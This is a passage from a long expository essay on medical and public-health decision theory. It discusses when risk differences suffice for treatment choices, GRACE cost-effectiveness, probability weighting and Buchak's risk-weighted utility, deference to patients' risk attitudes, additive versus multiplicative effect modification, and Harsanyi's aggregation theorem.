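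Government spending doesn't fit the prediction either. Pratt and Zeckhauser report that some US regulations aimed at very small baseline risks cost substantially more per death averted than other regulations, and suggest that regulators had overestimated those risks. Neither case disproves the formula as advice, but it isn't a reliable way to predict what people will pay.

### Several outcomes at once

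Most drugs change the chances of more than one thing. If the harms simply add up, each outcome contributes its own risk difference multiplied by its own harm:

EU(treat) − EU(no treatment) = Σ h_j × (p0_j − p1_j)

Here h_j is the harm of outcome j, and a side effect that the drug makes more common has a negative risk reduction. The risk differences are then enough, and it doesn't matter whether the same patients suffer several of the outcomes.

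The harms of different outcomes often can't simply be added together. Suppose a stroke lowers a patient's utility by 0.4 and a serious bleed lowers it by 0.2, but a bleed makes no further difference to someone who has had a stroke. A drug lowers the risk of stroke from 20% to 15% and raises the risk of a bleed from 5% to 14%. Adding the harms separately gives a small net benefit of 0.020 − 0.018 = 0.002. But this counts bleeds in stroke patients as extra harm, so we have to add back 0.2 for each patient who has both. If 1% of untreated patients and 2% of treated patients have both, the net benefit rises to 0.004. If the figures are 3% and 1%, it becomes a net harm of 0.002. The four risks are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how often the outcomes occur together under each treatment. The same problem arises with the burden that only survivors feel, where death is one of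 the outcomes.

Hammitt's model of a dangerous illness shows how this affects priorities. The illness kills some patients, and survivors lose a fraction of their health, called the severity. Reducing the severity helps only those who survive, so palliative care is worth less when the illness is more lethal. Likewise, preventing deaths is worth less when survivors are in very poor health. In the model, a one-percentage-point cut in the death rate among the ill is worth more than the same cut in severity only if the death rate is higher than the severity.

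Hopkins (2025) uses the additive approach in *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions*. His method comes from sports science and borrows from health technology assessment. It assigns points to each possible size of benefit or harm, multiplies them by the probability of that size, and adds the corresponding product for each side effect. Hopkins acknowledges that this treats the attributes as independent and that nobody has validated the scale.

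For risks below 10%, his points depend on the ratio of the risks, so halving a risk from 0.04% to 0.02% gets as many points as halving it from 8% to 4%. Out of 10,000 people, the first change spares 2 and the second spares 400. A side effect could be worth accepting for the second change but not for the first, yet it would count equally against both.

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US organisation that assesses the value of new drugs, uses models built on health states. Its *2023 Value Assessment Framework* describes models that estimate how patients move between states and assign a utility to each one, often from a standard classification such as the EQ-5D. A state can combine outcomes, such as being both disabled and in pain, and its utility then applies to the combination. The shares of patients in each state under each treatment are joint probabilities. This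 avoids the error in the stroke example, but only if the modellers define states for the combinations that matter and have data on how often they occur.

### Risk aversion over levels of health

A patient's risk aversion makes no difference when there are only two outcomes. But health comes in many degrees, and then the shape of the utility function matters, as it did for money.

Standard cost-effectiveness analysis measures health on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health, and multiplies it by time to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A gain of 0.1 for a year therefore counts the same whether the patient starts at 0.1 or at 0.8. *The Generalized Risk-Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness (GRACE) Model for Measuring the Value of Gains* (Lakdawalla and Phelps, 2023) instead values health with a utility function W(H) that can curve. If W flattens as health improves, each further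 gain adds less value.

Suppose W(H) is the square root of H and a society pays $100,000 for a QALY. Standard analysis values a gain of 0.1 for a year at $10,000. Under GRACE, the same gain is worth about $13,100 to someone who rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and about $5,400 to someone who rises from 0.8 to 0.9. In general, for a utility function of the form H to the power γ, with γ between 0 and 1, the value of a small gain to a patient with no previous disability is:

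K × γ × [1 / (1 − ℓ)]^(1 − γ)

K is the standard value of a unit of health, and ℓ is the share of a person's health that the untreated illness takes away. When γ is 1, the expression equals K, so the standard method is a special case. When γ is 0.5, GRACE values a unit of health at less than K if the untreated illness takes away less than 75% of a person's health, and at more than K if it takes away more. Lakdawalla and Phelps also add a multiplier for permanent disability.

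Someone applying GRACE therefore needs to know the average gain in a trial, how ill untreated patients become, and how widely the results vary in both groups. Suppose a drug brings every patient's health to 0.6, and untreated patients average 0.5. With the square-root function, the drug is worth about 50% more if untreated patients split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 than if they all end up at 0.5, because it also removes the danger of ending up at 0.2.

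GRACE treats the risk of death differently. Lakdawalla and Phelps follow most of health economics in assuming that expected utility is linear in the probability of survival. If a drug changes only the chance of dying, and survivors' health is the same either way, the baseline risk of death drops out of the calculation, as it did for a patient with two outcomes. Severity matters in GRACE because of its effect on quality of life rather than on the probability of survival.

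Critics question whether anyone should use the curve. One objection is that it can count risk aversion twice. Researchers can measure the value of a health state with a standard gamble, by asking what risk of immediate death a person would accept for a chance of full health. The resulting value already includes the person's attitude to risk, so expected utility is linear in it and needs no further curve. ICER gave the danger of double counting as one reason for leaving severity to its committees' judgement. Chen, Doctor and colleagues (2025), in *Response to the Draft Report of the Health Economics Methods Advisory (HEMA)*, agree that people would be risk-neutral over a QALY that fully captured their preferences. They argue that actual QALYs don't fully capture them, because consumers and payers put a premium on treating severe disease. That premium is weaker evidence than they suggest, since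 people may favour the very ill out of fairness rather than because they are risk-averse about their own health.

ICER, Canada's Drug Agency and England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) formed a group called HEMA. Its draft of October 2025 argued that decision-makers are usually risk-neutral about any one treatment, because each decision barely changes the health of the whole population. Chen and colleagues, who include Lakdawalla and Phelps, replied that patients can't use other people's gains to make up for their own losses.

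Both points are true, but which one matters depends on the payer's aim. Pooling makes the total number of QALYs predictable, so a payer that wants to maximise that total has no reason to be cautious. But pooling doesn't make each patient's utility function linear, so a payer that wants to buy what its members would have chosen for themselves beforehand has to take the curvature into account.

HEMA also said that no alternative to the QALY had been shown to match public or patient preferences. Lakdawalla's recent work is relevant to this, but it doesn't make GRACE simpler to apply. The Harvard Center for Health Decision Science reports that he has presented estimates in which the utility function varies with the reference health state. If so, analysts can't use one value of γ for every disease.

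How to count the cost is also in dispute. ICER points out that its price thresholds reflect the health that other patients lose when money goes to a new drug, so analysts who give extra weight to severity in the drug's benefits should give it to those losses as well. Chen and colleagues reply that health budgets aren't fixed and that real spending on the British health service grew 4.5-fold between 1956 and 2022. That growth doesn't rule out a new drug displacing other care in a given year.

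*Measuring the Budget Impact of Nondiscriminatory Cost-Effectiveness*, by Mulligan and colleagues, used ten years of ICER's models to estimate how GRACE would affect spending. GRACE raised the average justified price by 7.5% but total spending by only 2%, according to Healthcare Economist's *What is the impact of implementing GRACE on health care budgets?* (2025). Spending rose by 14.7% for 45 drugs and fell by 3.3% for the other 24, which tended to treat common, milder conditions. These figures imply that the 24 drugs accounted for about 70% of spending.

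So far GRACE has influenced the debate more than official practice. Yi, Meiwald and colleagues say in *The Impact of Generalized Risk Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness Analysis (GRACE) on Value Assessment*, a 2026 conference abstract, that ICER has formally adopted it. In its 2023 framework, however, ICER promised only to explore it. The abstract is more convincing on the practical difficulty of estimating how risk-averse people are about health and measuring how patients would fare without treatment. Once an effective treatment exists, few trials leave a group untreated, so analysts may have to estimate those outcomes from older data or from a model.

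## Preferences that are not linear in probability

Under expected utility theory, a patient with two possible outcomes needs only the risk difference, because each outcome is weighted by its probability. Since about 1980, economists and philosophers have developed theories in which an outcome's weight can differ from its probability. A patient whose preferences fit one of these theories needs both risks even when there are only two possible outcomes.

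### Weights instead of probabilities

Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in the early 1980s, ranks a gamble's outcomes from best to worst. Bleichrodt and Pinto's *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis* describes a weighting function w that rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. The weight of an outcome is w(the chance of that outcome or a better one) minus w(the chance of a better one). If w(q) = q, the weights equal the probabilities and the person maximises expected utility. Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, uses the same kind of weights, but people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and may weight the two differently.

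Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory has almost the same formula, but it is about how a rational person may choose, whereas economists mostly use the other two theories to describe how people choose. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), a blog post explaining the theory, first rewrites expected utility as the utility of the worst outcome, which is guaranteed as a minimum, plus each improvement in utility multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much. Buchak's only change is to apply to these chances a risk function, which does the same job as w. The weight of an outcome therefore depends on its rank among the gamble's outcomes as well as its probability, and Buchak treats expected utility as a special case.

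With two outcomes there is only one step:

Value = U(ill) + w(1 − p) × [U(well) − U(ill)]

A burden that is the same in both outcomes simply comes off the total, so the comparison becomes:

Value(treat) − Value(no treatment) = [w(1 − p1) − w(1 − p0)] × [U(well) − U(ill)] − (c1 − c0)

The risk difference has turned into a difference between two transformed chances, and its size depends on where the reduction starts.

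Suppose living has a utility of 1 and dying 0, and the patient weights a survival chance q by w(q) = q². A treatment that raises this chance from 98% to 99% is worth 0.9801 − 0.9604 = 0.0197. One that raises it from 10% to 11% is worth 0.0121 − 0.0100 = 0.0021. If the treatment has a burden of 0.01, the patient should accept it in the first case and refuse it in the second. Someone who maximises expected utility would be indifferent in both.

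The difference between two squares equals the difference between the numbers times their sum, so this patient in effect multiplies the risk difference by the sum of the two chances of survival, which is 1.97 in the first case and 0.21 in the second. To this patient, simvastatin's reduction of 1.8 percentage points is worth 0.031 when the risk of death falls from 14.7% to 12.9%, and 0.036 when it falls from 1.8% to zero. A patient with these preferences who rated the burden of the tablets at 3.3 on a scale of 100, or 0.033, should decline the drug at the higher risk and take it at the lower one.

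This caution can look like the effect of a curved utility function. Someone who values every dollar equally but squares the chance of winning would accept a sure $25 in place of a fair coin flip for $100, and so would someone with square-root utility. But if tickets pay either $100 or nothing, only the person who squares chances will pay more for a ten-point rise in the chance of winning near certainty.

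Side effects are also harder to handle, because subtracting their average harm no longer works. Suppose a drug is certain to cure the patient but has a one in ten chance of causing a rash, which would lower their utility from 1 to 0.9. For the patient who squares chances, the drug is worth 0.9 + 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.981, so the risk of a rash lowers the drug's value by 0.019, almost twice the average harm of 0.01.

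### Measuring the weights

Bleichrodt and Pinto interviewed 51 economics students in Barcelona, in two sessions two weeks apart. Each student imagined having one of two diseases without knowing which, and compared treatments that would give different numbers of healthy years depending on the disease. At first the two diseases were equally likely. For example, one treatment would give 55 years under the first disease and immediate death under the second, and the other would give 45 years under the first. The student said how many years the other treatment would have to give under the second disease to be equally good. Repeating this question produced a series of life spans separated by equal steps of utility. Because the probabilities never changed, their weights cancelled out. The researchers then varied the probabilities and worked out the weights from the new answers.

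| Chance of the better outcome | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median weight | 0.253 | 0.357 | 0.526 | 0.668 | 0.707 |

Raising the probability from 0% to 10% was worth 0.253 and raising it from 90% to 100% was worth 0.293, but between 25% and 75% a ten-point increase was worth only about 0.06 on average. Psychologists call the extra value of moving from impossible to possible the possibility effect, and the extra value of moving from possible to certain the certainty effect. Nearly nine in ten students showed both effects.

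Bleichrodt and Pinto could not reject the hypothesis that the weights rise in a straight line between 10% and 90%, although a test on so few people could easily miss a mild curve. The slope of that line is about 0.57. A patient with these weights could therefore decide from the risk difference if both risks fall in this range, but would need it to be about 1.8 times as large as an expected utility maximiser would.

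Other experiments on health agree on the general pattern but not on its size. Attema, Brouwer and L'haridon (2013), in *Prospect theory in the health domain*, found that utility was almost linear in gains of life-years, and attributed people's caution about gains to pessimism about probabilities. That is the sort of caution Buchak has in mind. Researchers often summarise the weights with Tversky and Kahneman's formula:

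w(q) = q^γ / [q^γ + (1 − q)^γ]^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weights equal the probabilities, and lower values bend the curve more. Bleichrodt and Pinto's average estimate was about 0.7. *QALYs without bias?* reports medians of 0.92 for gains in health and 0.84 for losses. At 0.92, raising a probability from 90% to 100% adds about 0.12 in weight, close to the 0.10 under expected utility. For gains, 42% of the participants had a γ above 1, so their weights bent the opposite way. An adviser who applied the median curve to every patient would misjudge many of their preferences.

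The students were choosing between imaginary life spans, and the lowest probability they faced was 10%. Most preventable risks are far smaller. In *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) asked more than 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina, how much more they would pay for safer versions of an insecticide and a toilet cleaner. Each product caused two kinds of injury, and each injury occurred 15 times per 10,000 bottles. Insecticide users without young children said they would pay $1.04 more a bottle to reduce both risks from 15 to 10 per 10,000, another $0.34 to go from 10 to 5, and another $2.41 to go from 5 to zero.

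In all four combinations of product and household, the last cut was worth at least four times as much as the one before it. Between 59% and 75% of respondents valued the last cut more, and at most 11% valued it less. This is strong evidence that people pay extra to remove a risk entirely, but weaker evidence of how they weight probabilities. Viscusi and colleagues point out that a completely safe product also spares its user worry and having to think about the risk. If that is the reason, buyers may still be maximising expected utility, with worry as one of the outcomes. Probability weights also can't explain why the first cut was worth three times as much as the second. Viscusi and colleagues attribute the fall partly to buyers having less money left, but spending a dollar makes little difference to anyone's wealth. Some shoppers may simply have been paying for the idea of a safer product.

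Respondents reacted much more strongly to increases in risk than to reductions. When the interviewers proposed adding one injury of each kind per 10,000 bottles, between 62% and 77% of respondents said the product was too risky to buy at any price. A patient who reacts like this would need to know whether a treatment removes a risk or adds one, as well as the size of the change.

*Willingness to pay for reductions in health risks when probabilities are distorted* (Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt, 2006) adds probability weights to the formula for what a person should pay for a small cut in risk. The payment is multiplied by the slope of w at the person's current chance of good health, and the average value of a dollar also depends on the weights. With Bleichrodt and Pinto's estimates, weighting raises the payment whenever the baseline risk is below about 15%. At a baseline of 0.5%, the slope is about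 3.8, so the person would pay nearly four times as much as an expected utility maximiser. Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt are cautious about that figure because it extrapolates far beyond the probabilities the students faced.

Their result may explain why an earlier survey by Kerry Smith and William Desvousges found the reverse of the dead-anyway effect: people would pay less for a given cut in risk when the baseline risk was higher. It also fits Russian roulette. Removing the only bullet makes survival certain, whereas going from four bullets to three raises the chance of survival from a third to a half, in the middle of the range, where most people's weights rise slowly.

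### Weights in a decision tree

Health economists often compare treatments with a decision tree, in which each branch is a possible result with its own probability. They convert each end point into money by multiplying its QALYs by a threshold, the most a payer will spend on one QALY, and subtracting the cost. They then choose the treatment with the highest average. Smith (2023), in *Considering Risk Aversion in Economic Evaluation*, keeps the money values but changes the probabilities. He multiplies the probabilities along each path to get a single ranked list of final results for each treatment, then applies Tversky and Kahneman's formula. Applying the formula at each fork in the tree instead can give a different answer, so Smith insists on choosing one method and keeping to it.

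In his example, surgery has an expected value of 13,795 and medical care 11,370. With the weights, surgery scores 9,203 and medical care 9,282, so the choice switches to medical care. The calculation requires the probability of every branch under both treatments, not just the differences between them, as well as the cost and QALYs at every end point, the threshold and a value of γ.

The size of the switch is not reliable. Smith sets γ at 0.25, far below experimental estimates. Bleichrodt and Pinto note that the weighting function rises across the whole range of probabilities only if γ is at least about 0.27. At 0.25, a 10% chance has a weight of 0.101 and a 20% chance has a weight of 0.098, so making a good result more likely can lower a treatment's score. Smith also gives two different expected values for surgery at the same threshold, 13,795 and 345, though surgery beats medical care with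 either value.

To counter the switch, Smith proposes paying clinicians extra for using the treatment that the standard analysis favours. He calculates the payment from the gap between the thresholds at which a risk-averse and a risk-neutral decision-maker would adopt it. This makes sense if the clinicians' caution is an obstacle to better care. But if their patients would also rather avoid the risk, and are entitled to, the payment encourages clinicians to override them.

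### The dispute over independence

The case for treating such caution as a mistake rests mainly on the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise to one that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise. Both gambles have the same chance of C, so C shouldn't affect the choice. Under Leonard Savage's similar principle for uncertain states of the world, a state in which two options have the same result should not affect the choice between them.

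We can represent a patient's prospects as 100 equally likely tickets. Without treatment, 98 tickets mean survival in one case and 10 in another. In both cases, treatment changes one ticket from death to survival and leaves the other 99 unchanged, so by Savage's principle those 99 can't affect the value of the change. The patient who squares the chance of survival violates this principle, because the change is worth 0.0197 in the first case and 0.0021 in the second.

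Many people violate it too. The best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In the version that Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, describes, someone draws a whole number from 1 to 100 at random. With the usual prizes, the options are:

| Option | Number 1 | Numbers 2 to 11 | Numbers 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| A2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
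| A3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| A4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Most people prefer A1 to A2 but A4 to A3. The two options in each pair differ only on the first 11 numbers, where A1 matches A3 and A2 matches A4, so no assignment of utilities can produce both preferences in someone who maximises expected utility. Both preferences can arise if we square the chance of winning at least each amount. If $5 million is twice as good as $1 million, A1 is then worth 1 and A2 is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, while A3 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and A4 is worth 2 × 0.1² = 0.02.

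In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), Buchak defends these preferences as rational, arguing that rational choice involves attitudes to risk as well as utilities and probabilities. Someone who cares more about guaranteed benefits or about what happens in the worse states may give little weight to a benefit that comes in only 30% of states, while someone else may care more about the better states. A1 guarantees a million dollars, and this guarantee is a feature of the whole gamble that can't be found by looking at the numbers one at a time. On this view, people can rationally care about such features, and the independence axiom is wrong to rule this out.

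One reply is Ahmed's remark that the gap between Savage's theory and people's actual choices may be irrelevant to how people should choose. Other philosophers accept the Allais preferences but redescribe the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than getting nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail. If so, A2 and A4 have different outcomes when the number is 1, and the preferences are consistent with expected utility theory. But the risk difference is still not enough. If dying after refusing a certain cure is worse than dying after refusing a slim chance of one, a patient has to know whether the treatment offers a certain cure.

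A more damaging objection is about choices made in stages. The person who squares chances prefers A1 to A2. Suppose they then learn that the number is 11 or lower. They must now choose between a certain $1 million, worth 1, and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, worth 0.83 × 2, or 1.65. They will switch to the gamble, although what they learned was always a possibility and the prizes haven't changed. Medical decisions often come in stages like this as test results arrive, which is why Smith had to choose between weighting whole paths and weighting each fork. Defenders reply that people can foresee the change and plan for it, or stick to their original plan. Neither is easy for a frightened patient, but that doesn't show the original preference was irrational.

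Buchak's supporters can also cite Rabin's calibration theorem, which shows that if a curved utility function alone explained why people turn down small monetary bets, they would have to turn down absurdly good large ones. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt takes this as strong evidence that utility curves can't account for all reasonable caution. But he also questions whether one risk function can cover all of a person's choices. If it can't, a doctor could not use a patient's investment choices to learn how the patient weighs a chance of dying. Philosophers are still revising Buchak's theory, and *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) proposes broader versions of it.

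### When a doctor chooses for a patient

If people can reasonably differ in their attitudes to risk, a doctor who chooses for a patient has to know whose attitude to use. Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, imagines a doctor who can't tell whether a patient has a mostly harmless condition or a disabling disease. A treatment cures the disease, does nothing for the other condition and always causes side effects. Suppose the chance of the disease is 8%, and the patient's utility is 1 for good health, 0.9 with side effects and 0 for the untreated disease. Withholding treatment has an expected utility of 0.92, compared with 0.9 for treating. But for a patient who squares the chance of the better outcome, withholding treatment is worth only 0.85, so the doctor should treat.

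Makins cites several studies in which doctors' own attitudes to risk affected their decisions, and argues that the patient's should count instead. Most people accept that doctors should defer to patients about how good or bad the outcomes are, either out of respect for their autonomy or because patients usually know what is good for them. He thinks both reasons apply equally to risk attitudes. One difficulty is that, on Buchak's account, a risk attitude is a way of pursuing one's aims and not a desire, and doctors don't have to copy a patient's other habits of choosing, such as deciding on gut instinct. Another is that some patients always play safe and wish they didn't. Makins therefore proposes that doctors defer to the risk attitude the patient endorses on reflection. He takes no position on whether every such attitude is rational, and *What about the reasonableness of patients' risk attitudes?*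 (2023) challenges him on this point.

Other critics doubt that doctors could find out which attitudes their patients endorse, or think that overriding a patient's actual attitude in favour of an endorsed one is itself paternalistic. These objections are strongest when the patient can't speak. For other patients, *Deference to patients' risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms* (2023) points out that the doctor's real question is whether to offer the treatment, since British doctors must share decisions with patients and obtain their consent. A doctor who does this doesn't need to measure the patient's attitude to risk, but does need to give the risks both with and without treatment. A patient who values certainty can't tell from a reduction of 8 percentage points whether the treatment would remove the risk or leave most of it.

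## Populations: welfare proportional to cases averted

A planner, such as a health ministry, chooses for N people instead of one. If nobody gets the treatment, N × p0 people fall ill on average, and if everybody gets it, N × p1 do. Suppose that each case lowers welfare by the same amount, v, and that treating one person costs c in the same units. If W is welfare with no cases and no treatment costs, then:

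Expected welfare(treat) = W − N × p1 × v − N × c

Expected welfare(no treatment) = W − N × p0 × v

Expected welfare(treat) − Expected welfare(no treatment) = N × (p0 − p1) × v − N × c

The benefit of treating N people, before costs, is N(p0 − p1)v, where p0 − p1 is the risk difference and v is the value of averting a case. If treatment costs c per person, the total cost is Nc. N cancels when the two are compared, so the planner should treat if and only if p0 − p1 > c / v.

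This is the same threshold rule as for a single patient, but applying it to a population also assumes that welfare is linear in the number of cases, as Huitfeldt and colleagues note.

With linear welfare, only the average number of cases matters, so the planner can ignore whether cases occur independently or all at once, as in an epidemic. However, the formula assumes that treating one person doesn't change anyone else's risk, which is often false for vaccines because they also protect the neighbours of vaccinated people. The planner then needs the risk difference between a community with the programme and one without it. A trial that compares individuals within one community may underestimate this difference.

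### Cost per case averted

Multiplying the number needed to treat by the cost per person gives the cost of averting one case. Under the threshold rule, the planner should treat if this cost is below v.

Suppose a treatment costs $50 per person and a ministry could offer it to three groups of 10,000 people.

| Group | Risk of the outcome | Cases averted | Risk ratio | Number needed to treat | Cost per case averted |
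|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 2% to 1% | 100 | 0.50 | 100 | $5,000 |
| Middle risk | 20% to 16% | 400 | 0.80 | 25 | $1,250 |
| High risk | 50% to 49% | 100 | 0.98 | 100 | $5,000 |

The treatment halves the risk in the low-risk group and barely changes it in the high-risk group, but it averts 100 cases in each. A planner who treats welfare as proportional to cases averted therefore values the two programmes equally. If the health service also saves $1,000 in treatment costs for each case averted, the net cost per case averted falls by $1,000 in every group and the ranking stays the same.

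With a budget of $500,000, the ministry can treat one group. If it ranks the groups by cost per case averted, it will treat the middle-risk group and avert 400 cases. If it ranks them by risk ratio, it will treat the low-risk group and avert 100, so 300 more people will fall ill for the same money. Treating the high-risk group would be just as wasteful, because its absolute benefit is no greater than the low-risk group's and its relative benefit is the smallest.

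The cost per person may also differ between groups. If the ministry could reach the low-risk group through schools for $10 a person, averting a case there would cost $1,000, and that group should come first. The ministry should therefore rank the groups by risk difference divided by cost per person.

### Each group's own risk difference

A trial that enrolled all three groups in equal numbers would find that treatment cut the overall risk from 24% to 22%. A ministry could correctly predict from this risk difference of 2 percentage points that treating all 30,000 people would avert 600 cases. The risk difference is enough if the ministry must treat everyone or no one.

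The overall risk difference isn't enough for a ministry that can choose whom to treat. Suppose the ministry values averting a case at $3,000. At an overall cost of $2,500 per case averted, treating everyone produces a net benefit of $300,000. Treating only the middle-risk group produces a net benefit of $700,000, because in the other two groups the treatment costs more than it is worth. A ministry with money to treat only 10,000 people also couldn't learn from the overall risk difference that choosing the middle-risk group would avert 400 cases, twice as many as choosing people at random.

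Few studies are large enough to estimate the risks in every subgroup separately, as Huitfeldt and colleagues point out. Without a direct estimate for a group, a planner usually has to calculate its risk difference from its baseline risk and a relative effect from the whole trial. The planner then needs the baseline risk even though the welfare function does not depend on it.

### Subgroup differences on the additive scale

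Epidemiologists say that a characteristic such as smoking modifies an effect if the effect differs between people with and without it. Comparing risk differences measures effect modification on the additive scale, and comparing risk ratios measures it on the multiplicative scale. The group that is more affected on one scale can be less affected on the other.

In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) give an example with 100 doses of a drug. The drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 9% in another. The risk ratio is higher in the first group (2.5 versus 2.25), but 100 doses would cure three more people in the first group and five more in the second. They conclude that the additive scale is more relevant for public health, and cite Kenneth Rothman, Sander Greenland and other epidemiologists who have argued the same since the late 1970s.

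Their real example uses data on lung cancer from Hilt and colleagues.

| | Risk without asbestos exposure | Risk with asbestos exposure | Risk ratio | Extra cases per 10,000 exposed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.11% | 0.67% | 6.1 | 56 |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.50% | 4.7 | 355 |

VanderWeele and Knol point out that removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, even though the risk ratio for asbestos is larger in non-smokers. Removal would avert the full 355 cases only if it lowered the risk to that of people who were never exposed, which is unlikely for those who have already inhaled the fibres. Smokers would still benefit more if removal eliminated the same share of the extra risk in both groups.

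Two groups can have the same risk ratio but very different risk differences. VanderWeele and Knol discuss factor V Leiden, an inherited mutation that makes the blood clot more easily. In one study, oral contraceptives multiplied the risk of a clot by about the same factor in women with and without the mutation. But carriers had about seven times the baseline risk, so the pill would cause about seven times as many extra clots among them as among the same number of non-carriers. A doctor who looked only at the risk ratios could wrongly conclude that the mutation doesn't matter to the decision.

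Finding an interaction on one scale is not a reason to target a group, because two factors that both affect an outcome must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. For example, if an exposure raises the risk from 2% to 5% in one group and from 7% to 10% in another, its effects are equal on the additive scale and unequal on the multiplicative one. Removing the exposure would avert the same number of cases per exposed person in either group.

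A planner can sometimes rank groups without knowing any absolute risk. Case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't, often yield only relative measures. Rothman's "relative excess risk due to interaction" is calculated from three risk ratios, all relative to people with neither factor:

RERI = RR(both factors) − RR(first factor only) − RR(second factor only) + 1

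In the lung cancer data the RERI is 40.9 − 8.6 − 6.1 + 1, or about 27. Because it is positive, removing asbestos averts more cases per person among smokers than among nonsmokers. The sign is enough to show this because dividing every risk by the same baseline can't change which of two differences is larger. But the planner can't use the RERI to calculate the cost per case averted, and VanderWeele and Knol warn that the RERI can be larger in a population where the additive interaction is smaller.

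Switching between an outcome and its opposite can also reverse a ranking by risk ratio. In an invented example in Shannin and Brumback (2021), *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, caffeinated tea raises the chance of passing a memory test from 70% to 90% in men and from 20% to 30% in women. The risk ratio for passing is higher in women (1.5) than in men (1.29), but the chance of failing falls by two-thirds in men and only an eighth in women. The risk difference is 20 percentage points for men and 10 for women, whether we count passing or failing. If risks are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the risk ratios for an outcome and its opposite rank the two groups differently one time in six. When both ratios give the same ranking, the risk difference gives it too.

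The 2007 explanatory article for STROBE, the reporting guideline for observational studies, describes a "consensus that the additive scale, which uses absolute risks, is more appropriate" for public health and clinical decisions (quoted in Thompson and Zhao 2020, *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction*). Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that researchers still commonly test for interaction on the multiplicative scale, perhaps because so many past studies were case-control studies. They also mention biological reasons for preferring the additive scale, but those concern how causes work together, and the argument about cases averted would hold even if the biology were multiplicative.

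### The arguments for linear welfare

The simplest argument for proportionality is that each case counts the same. If each case lowers welfare by v, however many others there are, then n cases lower it by n × v. This assumes that cases are equally severe and that the harm of each does not depend on the total. The second assumption can fail when a hospital runs out of beds, because patients who arrive later may do worse.

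Equal concern for everyone doesn't make welfare linear in the number of cases, though people sometimes defend linearity on that ground. Equal concern implies that welfare depends on how many cases there are and not on whose they are. A planner who ignores who the dead are can still think the thousandth death is worse than the first.

Another argument is that a planner should save the most lives. The total number of cases without treatment is the same however the ministry divides its money, so when the budget is fixed and the results of each policy are certain, averting the most cases always leaves the fewest. Any planner who cares only about the total, and prefers it to be lower, should choose the middle-risk group in the example above. Under these conditions, the epidemiologists' case for the additive scale doesn't depend on welfare being linear.

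Linearity matters when the planner decides how much to spend or doesn't know how many cases a policy will avert. Suppose one policy is certain to save 100 lives and another has an even chance of saving 250 or none. The second saves more lives on average (125). But the aim of saving the most lives doesn't by itself imply that the planner should maximize the average, so that step needs a separate argument.

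John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem assumes that each person's preferences and the planner's satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that everyone uses the same probabilities. It also assumes a Pareto condition, which in one form requires the planner to be indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

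An example shows why this rules out a curve. Imagine that 1,000 people face one of two prospects. Under one, a single coin flip decides whether all of them fall ill or none do. Under the other, a lottery picks exactly 500 people to fall ill. Each person has a 50% risk either way, so people who care only about their own health are indifferent. By the Pareto condition, the planner must be indifferent too. If W(n) is welfare with n cases, then:

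W(500) = ½ × W(0) + ½ × W(1,000)

Welfare with 500 cases is therefore halfway between welfare with none and with 1,000. The same reasoning works for any number of cases n if we compare a lottery that picks n people to fall ill and a lottery that has an n in 1,000 chance of making everyone ill. So W is a linear function of the number of cases.

A planner can reject this conclusion by rejecting one of the assumptions. Someone who thinks it much worse for all 1,000 people to fall ill together, or who thinks it fairer for everyone to share the same fate, will reject the Pareto condition for these two prospects. People whose preferences aren't linear in probability, as in Buchak's theory, violate the theorem's first assumption.

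There is also a dispute about what the sum means. Amartya Sen regarded Harsanyi's results as ways of representing preferences, with little ethical content. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes a similar worry, which the philosopher John Broome calls "the standard objection": the theorem's sum of utilities supports utilitarianism only if the utilities measure well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply to Sen in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start from a utilitarian ranking of options without risk, based on the sum of individual utilities, and show that an observer who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must evaluate options by a weighted version of that sum.

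Harsanyi's theorem makes each person's contribution to welfare linear in their own risk. Welfare is proportional to cases averted if the planner also treats people symmetrically, which gives them equal weights, and the illness is equally bad for everyone. Without these assumptions, the planner has to multiply each group's risk difference by that group's value of v. The baseline risks still drop out, but the cost per case averted is no longer enough to rank the groups correctly.

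Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970) that a government should usually evaluate an investment by its average return and ignore the risk, because taxpayers share the gains and losses. Suppose a programme is equally likely to cost $10 million more or $10 million less than planned, and each taxpayer has $100,000 and square-root utility. If 10,000 taxpayers share the cost, each could gain or lose $1,000 and would pay about $2.50 to avoid the uncertainty, or $25,000 in total. If a million taxpayers share it, each could gain or lose $10, and together they would pay about $250.

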